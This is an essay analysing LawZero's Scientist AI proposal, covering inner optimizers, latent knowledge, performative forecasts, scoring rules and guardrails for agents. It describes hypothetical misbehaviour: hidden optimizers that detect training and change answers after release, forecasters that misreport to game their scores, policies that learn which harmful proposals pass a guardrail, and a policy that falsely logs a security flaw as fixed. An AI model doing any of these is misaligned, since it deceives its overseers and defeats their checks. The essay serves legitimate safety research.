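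The paper's appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a network's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension per question, and counts the network as dangerous if an unusually large share of its error lies in a few harmful dimensions. This is exponentially rare if all directions are equally likely. But it may be much more common if the harmful errors lie along directions in which networks can vary a lot with little change in loss. Whether they do is an empirical question.

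Rarity at random initialisation is also hard to interpret for the networks that developers would deploy. Random networks are mostly harmless because they predict badly. *R*_shell allows for this by comparing only networks with similar loss, so harmless failures don't dilute the share among accurate networks. But a network with random weights answers near 0.5 to everything, and no realistic number of draws would produce an accurate one. In the low-loss bands, which matter most, *R*_shell is therefore a share among networks that nobody can sample by random initialisation.

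The intuition about random networks doesn't apply to those bands either, because rarity is reassuring only if nothing in training favours the rare networks. An accurate network already gives coordinated answers to millions of questions, which is extremely improbable by chance. Training finds such networks because accurate answers lower the loss. Bengio's talk used Go to show how rare goal-directed behaviour is: if one move in 100 is good and a win takes 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet programs play Go very well, because their training rewards winning.

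Consequence-invariance is supposed to remove any direct training signal that favours harmful effects. Danger could still correlate by chance with something training does respond to, such as accuracy or the shape of the loss surface. Bengio and colleagues expect this correlation to be weak, which would keep *C*_bad small. They suggest checking, among networks with the same loss, whether gradients or other quantities available to the training software predict signs of danger. They also propose training many networks and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but they acknowledge that finding few would not establish it.

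Even if the limit on enrichment doesn't hold, the network's deployment risk approaches that of the exact posterior as the network itself does. The posterior's risk is acceptable by assumption. This simpler result needs no claim about random networks, but it doesn't show how dangerous a network might be after a finite amount of training.

### An optimizer inside the weights

A network might develop an internal process that pursues goals even if developers never reward it for its effects. Bengio and colleagues call this an inner optimizer, citing *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Commenters on the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* debated a version of this worry. One pointed out that developers normally make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating, which involves no agent. Another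 replied that the model that predicts best may still be a consequentialist, meaning a system that makes choices based on their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

If that reply is right, training could favour inner optimizers for their accuracy alone, and *C*_bad could be large without any reward for consequences. However, a network could search through possible proofs or causes for a good explanation, much as a chess program searches through moves, and still have no preference about what happens after it answers. For the worry to hold, the search would also have to acquire a goal that extends beyond the question.

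LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety paper, says the predictor has "no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. Bengio and colleagues write more carefully that it "is given no stake". Their training rules can ensure that nobody gives the predictor a stake, but one could still form in its weights during training.

Their main reply is that the source of dangerous errors doesn't matter. A hidden optimizer, like an ordinary flaw, would have to produce a coordinated pattern of wrong harm estimates, so the theorem's set of dangerous predictors already includes it. It would also have to coordinate them without any record of earlier questions, since the predictor keeps none. They add that the Explainer has to state its reasons, and that the objective penalizes reasons that don't support the conclusion. An optimizer would then have to reveal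 its plans in the explanations or depart from the posterior, which would raise the loss.

An optimizer that answered wrongly only in a few unusual situations could increase the loss very little. If training gave equal weight to ten billion questions, 10,000 wrong answers would be one in a million. Even if each added 5 to the loss on its question, the average would rise by only 0.000005. Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, but there are a great many of those too. The reply therefore depends on the claim that such networks are rare and that training doesn't favour them. Lack of memory helps less than it might seem, because the same weights answer every question and can apply the same hidden rule each time.

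### Getting a model to report what it knows

A network might contain the information that a bridge is unsound without reporting it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in 2021. If developers train a network on bridges that inspectors judged correctly, it could learn to report either whether a bridge is sound or what an inspector would say. Both rules fit all the training examples and give different answers only when inspectors are fooled.

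Scientist AI is designed to let users ask directly whether a claim is true. In Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, it replaces "what would a human say next?" with "what is probably true?" The network learns about the bridge's condition as a cause of what inspectors say, so it can answer the two questions separately. This works to the extent that the factual form keeps its meaning, an assumption Bengio called the hard part.

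Bengio argues that safety doesn't require a full solution to ELK, which he doesn't claim to have. Suppose the predictor labels a statement true if its probability is close to 1, false if it is close to 0, and unknown otherwise. With enough data and computing power, the predictor should very rarely label a statement true or false when the posterior probability isn't close to 1 or 0. It might still answer "unknown" when it has computed the answer internally. He considers this acceptable for a guardrail, which can block an action whenever the predictor isn't confident that the risk is low.

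It is seldom certain whether a future harm will occur, so the same argument needs an extra step to cover it. In principle, the predictor can learn to judge statements about probabilities, such as "the posterior probability that the flood will destroy the bridge is between 0.90 and 0.95", and use them to give a range for the risk. Such a statement is already true or false, even though the fate of the bridge may not be settled yet.

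The guarantee holds only in the limit, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real predictor may be overconfident about some rare questions. Because of the optimizer's curse, a program that searches for the best action will find such questions more often than their rarity suggests. They assume that the network comes close to the posterior on the questions people and programs actually ask, which would have to include the questions such a search finds. They also accept that the network's internal activity may contain knowledge that it can't express in words and that the Explainer would never reveal.

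### What LawZero has tested

The case for the predictor is still theoretical. In its announcement, LawZero describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team proposes experiments to test those assumptions. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that they were evaluating each component at increasing scales. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA, which it plans to use to train and evaluate core components at scale. As of early December, LawZero appears to have published no experimental results on the predictor.

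In late November, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, which tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers switched off parts of a model's internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the model read one sentence. The models easily identified the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use this signal to recognise training. A hidden optimizer with that ability could answer honestly during training and change its answers after release.

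## When a prediction changes the decision or the outcome

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, whatever the forecast was, and the forecast does not affect the rain. Forecasts that people use to choose actions lack both advantages. If the town council builds the pumping station, nobody learns how many homes the diversion channel would have saved. If the council publishes a high risk of flooding, residents may put up their own barriers, which changes the damage the council was trying to forecast.

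### Forecasts that nobody can check

Adding results to the archive corrects overestimates of an action far better than underestimates, even when the predictor has no stake in the result. Suppose it overestimates how well one flood measure would work and underestimates another. The council builds the first and records a disappointing result, which is then used to train the next version of the predictor. The council never builds the second, so no record contradicts the low estimate.

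A more serious problem is that a forecaster, whether a person or a machine, can improve its score with a false forecast if it is scored on the action the user takes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells a 2010 example by the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm, in which action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. The user takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the user takes A, and the expected log loss is 0.69, because an even chance is the hardest to predict. If the forecaster instead reports 0.2 for A, the user takes B, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. The forecaster is not penalized for the false figure because nobody tries A, but the user's chance of success is halved.

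Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this when there is one forecaster and the user always takes the action with the best forecast. A scoring rule is symmetric if its scores don't depend on which outcomes the user wants. Log loss is one example.

The same thing happens in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders take turns revising a forecast for each possible action. The organiser then takes the action that looks best and pays traders only for how much they improved the forecast for that action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar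 forecast, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and her correction earns an expected 2/9 of a point.

### What it takes to reward honest advice

Chen and colleagues proved that such a market can reward honesty about every action only if the organiser might take any of them. The organiser has to pick at random, giving each action *a* some probability *R(a)* above zero, and divide the usual score *s* by that probability:

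$$S(a,p,o)=\frac{s(p_a,o)}{R(a)}$$

Here *p_a* is the forecast for action *a* and *o* is the outcome. If the organiser takes an action one time in 100, its forecast counts 100 times as much when the action is taken, so on average every forecast has the same weight. In the example with actions A and B, an honest forecaster's expected loss is now 0.69 + 0.56 = 1.25, whatever the probabilities of the two actions. Reporting 0.2 for A raises it to 1.48. Chen and colleagues compare the organiser to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and the rarely graded ones count for more.

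The random choices can be very rare, but then scores accumulate slowly. To score 1,000 forecasts about an action that it takes once in 10,000 decisions, a program has to make about ten million decisions. It also has to take the action whenever the random choice selects it. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to this if the action is bad enough. For example, no council would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out a plan that drowns the next village just to give its forecaster an incentive to be honest.

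The user can avoid randomising by asking an expert to recommend an action and then following the recommendation. Paying the expert for forecasting the result accurately would fail, because a certain disaster is easier to predict than a probable success. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that the payment has to work like shares in the user's project. For example, the council could sell shares that each pay one euro per home saved, offering one share at each price from 1 to 150 euros. An expert who expects the best measure to save 75 homes buys the shares that cost less than 75 euros, which reveals the estimate. Owning the shares also gives the expert a reason to recommend that measure.

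But the council can reliably learn only the expected value of the measure's results. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a payment that rewards good recommendations can't also strictly reward accuracy about anything else in the outcome. The expert would make the same purchases whether the measure was certain to save 75 homes or had an even chance of saving 150 or none, although the council may care a lot about the difference.

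If the expert is a machine, giving it shares amounts to training it on reward. It does best by making the user's project succeed, and it also makes the choice. The council must state in advance how much each outcome is worth, something people hoped to avoid by using a predictor. Hudson adds that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the user values or how honestly the user reports it.

These incentives to mislead arise only if developers score the predictor on decisions it informs, not if they train it on a fixed archive.

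### A bank that fails because of the forecast

Suppose an AI system publishes its estimate of the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the estimate is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. If it is 0.5 or higher, they withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

| Published probability | Actual probability of failure | Expected log loss |
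|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Two of these forecasts, 0.10 and 0.99, are correct once published. Each is a fixed point, meaning that *f(p)* = *p*, where *f(p)* is the probability of failure after the system publishes *p*. Expected log loss is much lower for 0.99, because a near-certain collapse is easier to predict than the fate of a bank that will probably survive. A system that publishes whichever forecast has the lowest expected loss will therefore publish 0.99 and almost certainly cause the bank to fail.

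Checking the forecasts against events would not reveal the problem, because if the system did this to 100 such banks, about 99 would fail, as predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, note that true predictions are hard to fault and argue that automation makes the problem worse.

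*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the usual term, "performative", for predictions that affect what they predict. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that its use produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that its own use produces. In the bank example, predictions of 0.10 and 0.99 are both stable, but only 0.99 is optimal.

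The difference matters for how developers update a system. Suppose they publish a forecast, record how often such banks fail, refit the model to the records and repeat. If the first forecast is 0.30, about 10% of the banks fail, and the next forecast is 0.10 and stays there. If the first forecast is 0.60, nearly all of them fail and the forecast settles at 0.99. Refitting doesn't involve comparing these two fixed points, so it doesn't favor the one where the banks collapse. But whether most of the banks fail then depends on the first forecast, and nobody has chosen that outcome.

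A developer might try to correct the preference for 0.99 by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the bank fails. In ordinary forecasting this would change nothing, because the forecaster can't affect the event. Here, a penalty of 0.31 is just enough to make 0.10 the better forecast. But it also rewards the system for keeping the bank open, which gives it the kind of goal about the world that training a predictor was supposed to avoid.

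*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, describes the same problem on a much larger scale. The Predict-O-Matic is a forecasting machine that its makers intended only to be accurate. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, which quotes the story, stocks rise when the machine predicts a rise, and many people vote based on its predictions. A character also worries that the machine will push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict.

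### When the best-scoring forecast is false

The bank's depositors reacted only at a threshold. If people react gradually, a system that minimises its expected loss may publish an incorrect forecast. Suppose developers score the system by squared error, and a second bank fails with probability *f(p)* = 0.21 + 0.3*p*, where *p* is again the published figure. The only fixed point is 0.30, where the expected squared error is 0.210. Publishing 0.15 lowers the probability of failure to 0.255 and the expected squared error to 0.201. This forecast is wrong by more than ten percentage points, but it scores better because it makes the outcome more predictable.

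Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that this is the normal case. For smooth reactions drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one. They also limited how wrong it can be. For squared error and two outcomes, the limit is

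$$|f(p)-p|\le \alpha\,\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

where α is the most that the true probability can change per unit of change in the published one. For the second bank, this gives 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, which is exactly the error. Forecasts with little influence are therefore nearly honest. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen reactions, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as a straight-line distance.

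With two outcomes, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as one likes, but it must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of paying a forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. A rule that produces forecasts close to fixed points can still favour one fixed point over another, as log loss does for the first bank.

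These results assume that something selects forecasts for their accuracy after release. Training on old records doesn't do this directly, but Hudson lists several ways such selection could still arise. A model might learn to search among possible answers for the one with the best expected score. It might also learn from history that accuracy is good and, once released, use its influence to be accurate. Consequence-invariant training rules out deliberate selection by developers, but customers could still favour a company that publishes 0.99 for fragile banks over one that publishes 0.10, because the first company would have the better record.

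### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The best-known early remedy comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume the worst about the system, which they call an oracle: that it is extremely intelligent, maximises its reward and would manipulate its readers if that paid. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the event and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. If *E* is the event that the machine hides the answer, the reward is

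$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where *I_E* is 1 if *E* happens and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity to be predicted, *o* is the answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can gain reward only when nobody sees its answer, so its best strategy is to predict *F* as it would be if nobody did. It has nothing to gain from persuading readers of anything.

This works for the first bank if its chance of failing is 0.10 when no forecast appears. The oracle answers 0.10, and the bank's depositors stay calm when they read it. In general, though, the published answer may be wrong once people have read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, a company had a fixed profit. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw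 the forecasts, so the companies whose forecasts people read earned 30% more than predicted. For a company that would have earned 6 if nobody had seen its forecast, the forecast was 6 and the profit was 7.8. The fixed point would have been 10.5.

It is good for a warning to turn out wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures and later seems mistaken because the measures worked. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that predictions of risk should be self-negating, and proposes a design in which the machine only imagines that its answer is hidden, so no one has to hide real answers. The forecast then depends on how well the machine models a world where no one sees its answer.

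The method is much less useful for choosing an action. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that if someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, the answer is informative only if doctors give the treatment when the machine hides the answer. To compare three couriers, the clinic would sometimes have to book each of them without seeing the forecasts. This is the same random choice that Chen and colleagues describe, and it has the same drawback when one of the options is dangerous. The user still makes the decision, because the oracle has no incentive to influence it.

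Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose an oracle whose answers people always read, but which can only choose from a short list of safe answers. This prevents manipulation through clever wording, but it doesn't prevent the collapse of the bank, since "the bank will fail" could easily be on the list. They warn that the worst questions for such an oracle are those where giving an answer makes that answer likely to come true, because the oracle then determines the outcome.

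### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy allows people to read every forecast and always take the action they prefer. At least two forecasters predict the result of each action. After the user has acted, each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i=s(p_{i,a},o)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(p_{j,a},o)$$

where *n* is the number of forecasters and *a* the action taken. An easy outcome raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains by steering the user towards it.

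In the example with actions A and B, suppose the user believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster reports 0.2 for A and the other reports the honest 0.5, the user takes A and the liar scores 0.22 less than the honest forecaster. If both report 0.2, the user takes B and both score zero, but either could gain 0.22 by reporting 0.5 instead, so the joint lie is unstable. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and every forecaster reports honestly on that action. He also proved that among symmetric scoring rules only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers can't expect the incentive to appear by accident. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that in general settings where forecasts have effects, the only proper scoring rules are constants, which give every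 forecast the same score. It mentions Hudson's competition as a way around this.

The forecasters still have only a weak incentive to be accurate about actions the user rejects. The user can strengthen it by sometimes choosing at random from only the acceptable actions. This is a large improvement on the earlier result, under which the council might have to flood the village.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately rewarded the model for influencing the user's choice. Without competition, the model became very accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all actions rose briefly and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Competition between two slightly different versions of one model also removed manipulation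 that the model had already learned, and it worked faster than training the model in a setting where its forecasts had no influence.

The main proofs assume that all forecasters have access to the true probabilities. Two copies of one model may share the same mistakes, in which case neither gains by correcting them. Hudson also shows that the user can search a huge set of actions by repeatedly asking which half contains the better choice. This takes about 67 comparisons for the 10²⁰ twenty-step plans that were far too many to check individually. But a forecaster can only answer if it can predict what the user would end up choosing from each half, so the forecasters do most of the search.

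In the bank example, competition between forecasters doesn't by itself determine whether the bank survives. Suppose two competing systems each send a forecast to a program that publishes one of them. If the program publishes the lower figure, the only stable result is that both report 0.10. If it publishes the higher, both report 0.99. The forecasters no longer have an incentive to influence whether the bank fails, but whoever wrote the publishing rule has determined the outcome, perhaps without noticing. Hudson's theorem avoids this by using a separate forecast for each possible response, but that requires a single decision-maker who controls the response, and the bank's depositors number in the thousands and act separately.

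### Treating the published answer as an action

Scientist AI makes the publishing decision explicit. The code that checks answers for harm already asks the predictor what would happen if it released a given answer. It can also ask how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes 0.10, 0.20 and so on, and look for figures that meet a condition from Bengio and colleagues:

$$q=Q\big(\text{fail}\mid c,\,do(\text{publish } q)\big)$$

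where *c* describes the circumstances. It finds 0.10 and 0.99. The predictor has no preference between them, because it only reports what would follow from each. The scaffold picks one by criteria that people have written down and can inspect, such as choosing the less harmful figure, and publishes 0.10.

This is the only one of the three remedies that aims for a published forecast to be correct after people have reacted to it. The fixed-point equation also prevents the scaffold from deliberately publishing a false forecast to reduce harm. For the second bank, publishing 0 would reduce the chance of failure from 0.30 to 0.21. A scaffold designed only to minimize harm would therefore publish 0, but the fixed-point requirement rules it out because the forecast would be false.

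The predictor has to model how people will react to its forecasts, but an archive that ends before its release contains no examples of this. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. It is an open question whether a predictor could learn from these how depositors behave in a panic. If it predicts that depositors will withdraw their money when the published probability of collapse reaches 0.5, but they actually withdraw at 0.08, publishing 0.10 causes the collapse. The search can also take a lot of computation. Checking every whole percentage for one forecast takes 101 queries, but ten forecasts that affect one another have about 10²⁰ combinations.

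Choosing the less harmful fixed point is easy for a bank but much harder for an election. Suppose a candidate wins with probability 0.3 if the published figure is below 0.5, because discouraged supporters stay at home, and with probability 0.7 otherwise. Either forecast would be correct if published, and both have the same expected log loss, so whoever writes the scaffold's criteria would be choosing which candidate to help. The scaffold could instead publish nothing, which is probably the better default when people disagree about which outcome is better.

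Sometimes there is no fixed point, so no single forecast can be right. Suppose a health authority acts against an outbreak only if the published forecast is 0.5 or higher, and the probability of the outbreak is 0.2 if it acts and 0.9 if it doesn't. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold publish the figure closest to the probability that would result, which here is 0.5, although the real probability would then be 0.2. It would be more useful to publish both conditional probabilities. They stay correct whatever the authority decides, as long as the forecast affects the outbreak only through that decision and the authority makes the choice itself.

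Every query from a scaffold that chooses actions already names an action, so the prediction is conditional on that action. When the clinic's program requests the probability that a shipment will arrive cold if sent by road, the answer doesn't depend on whether the program then books the courier. The answer can still become wrong if other people see it and react. For example, the courier company might give the shipment less attention if it learns that the clinic expects success.

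## From single predictions to a system that acts

A program that books one courier needs only one round of queries, but one that looks after a clinic's computers has to act many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Suppose the clinic's booking system has a security flaw, and the manager wants the flaw fixed by midnight without losing any bookings. *AI Safety* (2026) uses a software patch to explain how Scientist AI would handle such a job. A scaffold proposes installing the patch, the predictor estimates the benefit, the harm and the uncertainty, and the program compares these estimates with limits people set beforehand.

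### One turn of the loop

The scaffold first records the system's status as a list of statements. A language model then proposes actions, and the scaffold queries the predictor about each one. The last column of the table shows the rise in the log-odds of losing bookings, compared with leaving the system alone and calling a technician. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Flaw closed by midnight | Clinic loses bookings | Rise in log-odds of harm |
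|---|---|---|---|
| Install the patch now | 0.95 | 0.040 | 1.42 |
| Test the patch on a copy, then install it | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.18 |
| Leave the system alone and call a technician | 0.30 | 0.010 | 0 |

Without a guardrail, the program would install the patch at once. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks that, so the program chooses to test first. It copies the database, records the action and its result, and repeats the loop with the longer record.

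That record is the system's only memory. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio aimed to build a predictor with no memory or state of its own. Bengio and colleagues allow the guardrail's queries to include the history of earlier queries but don't require them to. Leaving that history out would be dangerous for a system that acts. Copying patient records to a test server may be harmless, and so may opening an empty test server to the patch's vendor. Doing both leaks the records, and the predictor can predict the leak only if the query about opening the server includes the fact that the records were copied there. The scaffold also has to enter its own past actions as interventions, or the predictor will treat them as evidence of what an expert knew.

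The guardrail compares each action with a default. For a predictor that only answers questions, the default is usually silence, but Bengio and colleagues note that a system that acts needs a conservative default action or policy. Calling a technician is a sensible default before the installation starts, but stopping halfway through might leave the clinic with no booking system. A bad default also lets risky actions through the guardrail. If stopping halfway has a 20% chance of losing bookings, an action with a 25% chance raises the log-odds of losing them by only 0.29 and passes.

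Small risks can also add up over a long task. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the steps, either in fixed shares or by keeping a running account. With a budget of 1.0 and twenty steps, equal shares of 0.05 would block the test on a copy. A running account would allow it and leave 0.82 for the rest of the job. With either method, designers would have to establish how the risks of separate steps combine for each use.

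### Predicting its own later choices

Copying the database helps only if somebody then runs the test. The predictor's 0.90 was for a query that named both steps. Suppose the scaffold queries the predictor about copying alone, and half of the technicians in the archive who made a copy never ran the full test. If the patch works 90% of the time after a full test and 40% of the time without one, the predictor should give 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65. A temporary workaround that succeeds 80% of the time would then score higher than copying, even though the program would always have run the test and the patch would have worked 90% of the time. The prediction can also be too high, because experts usually finish the job well after a given first step and the program can't.

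The scaffold can fix this by stating how it will choose the later steps:

$$V(h,a)=P\big(\text{success}\mid h,\ do(a),\ \text{later steps follow rule }\pi\big)$$

where *h* is the record so far. But if π is "take whatever the predictor rates highest", the predictor has to forecast its own later answers. For a short task, the scaffold can work backwards. It finds the best last step for every situation that might arise, then the best step before that, and so on. Long tasks have far too many possible situations.

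Using forecasts that assume people will choose the later steps takes less computation. If those forecasts are exact, a program that takes the highest-rated action at every step does at least as well on average as the people in the archive. This standard result in dynamic programming is called policy improvement. In the example, this method gives 80% instead of the possible 90%. Once the archive includes the program's own careful tests, copying will get a higher rating.

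### Tools and new information

A scaffold doesn't need a separate goal of learning things. Suppose a patch gains the clinic 10,000 euros if it is compatible with the database and costs it 10,000 if it isn't, and the predictor gives a 0.7 probability that it is compatible. Installing the patch untested is worth 4,000 euros on average. If the clinic first runs a test that is right 90% of the time, the probability that the patch is compatible and passes is 0.63, and the probability that it is incompatible but passes is 0.03. Installing the patch only after a pass is then worth 0.63 × 10,000 − 0.03 × 10,000 = 6,000 euros on average, before the cost of the test. The test adds 2,000 euros, so a scaffold that simply compares expected values will choose to run it whenever it costs less than that.

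Scientists often run experiments without a particular decision in view. For this purpose, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor can estimate information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about a question:

$$IG(e)=H(\theta)-\sum_o P(o\mid do(e))\,H(\theta\mid o,do(e))$$

Here *e* is the experiment, *o* is its result, θ is the unknown fact, and *H* is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The information gain from the compatibility test is 0.46 bits. A system that looks for informative experiments would also have the safety goal of not harming people, and the guardrail would check that it meets this goal.

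A test is worth nothing to the manager once no result could change the decision, but it can still have a positive information gain. A scaffold that maximises information gain would therefore keep finding experiments to run for as long as anything relevant remained uncertain. Scientist AI's predictor has no incentive to gather information, so any such open-ended search would come from the scaffold, and the scaffold's designer would have to limit it.

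Bengio and colleagues set conditions on tool use to answer the objection that it is inherently agentic. A tool call must reduce the approximation error on the current query. The predictor may use the result only as information on which the answer depends, and the call must not train the predictor to steer the world. Imported documents must first go through contextualization, so a claim in the vendor's release notes becomes "the vendor stated that the patch is compatible".

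A calculator easily meets these conditions. Installing a patch also calls outside software, but it doesn't meet them because its purpose is to change something, so the scaffold has to treat it as an action and check it for harm. A web search falls in between because it brings in information but may also reveal to the website's owner that the clinic has a security flaw.

Developers may want a learned component to choose the tool calls. Bengio and colleagues say that such a component should be scored on how much it improves the predictor's training objective *J*, rather than on an effect in the world. The component would still learn from a score, but a far less dangerous one than profit or approval. However, because a tool's result becomes part of the question, the component could learn to make calls that lead to easier questions, unless developers compare its choices on the same question.

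### Bengio's plan for an agent

The scaffold searches with a finished predictor, whereas Bengio's planned agent would use one jointly trained network to choose actions and judge harm. He told 80,000 Hours that a separately trained policy with data on the guardrail's past rejections could learn which harmful proposals the guardrail wrongly approves, much as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. He considers a fully adversarial contest between policy and guardrail hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect. A developer who trains both together can avoid optimising the policy too far where the harm estimates are uncertain.

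He didn't give the training rule. One simple version would treat the upper limit of each action's confidence interval as its harm. Suppose the tested patch has an estimated harm of 0.012 and an upper limit of 0.015, while an untried tool that rewrites the whole database has an estimate of 0.004 and an upper limit of 0.09. This rule would rate the tool as much more harmful than the patch, even though its estimate is lower. If training gives no credit for actions with high upper limits, it won't push the policy to get better at finding them.

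*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses uncertainty in a related way, but its agent hands control to a trusted mentor when optimising looks risky. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time. It also proves that the agent's own optimising does not trigger any given event with a simple description before a mentor has. This would rule out many disasters that no competent mentor would cause. However, the proofs concern an idealised agent with a universal Bayesian prior, which no computer can calculate exactly, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

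Using one network both to rate actions and to estimate their harm keeps the two functions from working against each other, but it also gives both the same gaps in knowledge. If the network never learned that a certain tool corrupts databases, it may overrate using the tool, underestimate the harm and be confident about both. Bengio answers that the guarantee depends on the same kind of argument as for the predictor, not on the uncertainty estimates. He expects the chance that the agent achieves a "challenging and harmful" goal to be exponentially small.

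The safety argument is harder to make for an agent than for a predictor. A predictor's training never needs to favour coordinated pursuit of an outcome. But a useful agent has to achieve challenging goals, so its training must favour networks that coordinate many actions. The argument then depends on training favouring such coordination only when it is harmless, which again requires good estimates of harm.

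The July 2026 safety paper doesn't cover agents, but it assigns any agency the system needs to explicit code that people can audit. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* does the same and leaves the details for later. A policy stored in a network's weights isn't code that people can read, and Bengio has not yet explained publicly how the two ideas fit together. In late November, LawZero's research page listed no paper on an agentic version, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the page didn't list the July paper either.

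### Has reward returned?

Searching at run time doesn't change the predictor's weights, so it adds no reward to training. But it is slow. If the scaffold compares 100 plans with 20 possible outcomes at each of 20 steps, it queries the predictor 40,000 times. Designers will want a network that outputs a good action in one pass, and they can train one from the predictor's answers in several ways.

Suppose that for a second security flaw, a language model proposes a patch 50% of the time, a workaround 49% of the time, and marking the flaw as closed in the system's log 1% of the time. The patch succeeds in 80% of cases and the workaround in 60%, and the predictor estimates both rates correctly. But it gives the log entry a 95% chance of success, because in the archive, people nearly always made that entry after a real repair. When the model makes the entry, the flaw is actually repaired only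 10% of the time, because somebody else happens to fix it. The table shows what each kind of training would produce.

| Policy | Marks the log | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's ordinary proposals | 1% | 70% | 70% |
| Samples in proportion to predicted success | 1.4% | 72% | 71% |
| Imitates a search over 10 proposals | 10% | 81% | 73% |
| Imitates a search over 100 proposals | 63% | 90% | 36% |
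| Raises predicted success by gradient | 100% | 95% | 10% |

**Sampling in proportion to predicted success.** The policy aims at

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\gamma(a)\,\hat q(a)$$

where γ is the distribution of ordinary proposals and *q̂* the predicted probability of success. This is success conditioning with predicted instead of recorded outcomes. No action can become more than 1/0.70, or about 1.4, times as likely as before, so the false log entry stays rare. The factor γ is essential. A policy that sampled the three actions in proportion to *q̂* alone would mark the log 40% of the time.

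The gain is small, because the policy keeps most of the language model's habits. The method can also turn out to be reward training in another form. If developers let the policy generate actions and adjust it towards π\* by minimising the KL divergence from π\*, the update is a policy gradient with the reward

$$R(a)=\log\hat q(a)+\log\gamma(a)-\log\pi_\theta(a)$$

Generative flow networks, which Bengio's research group introduced in 2021, learn to sample in proportion to a score. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) combines this kind of sampling with a standard reward-training algorithm, and it cites a 2024 paper by Tiapkin and colleagues that treats generative flow networks as a form of reinforcement learning. A defender can reply that the last term in the formula makes a large difference. That term lowers an action's reward as the action becomes more common,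 so training stops at π\* instead of putting all the probability on the highest-scoring action.

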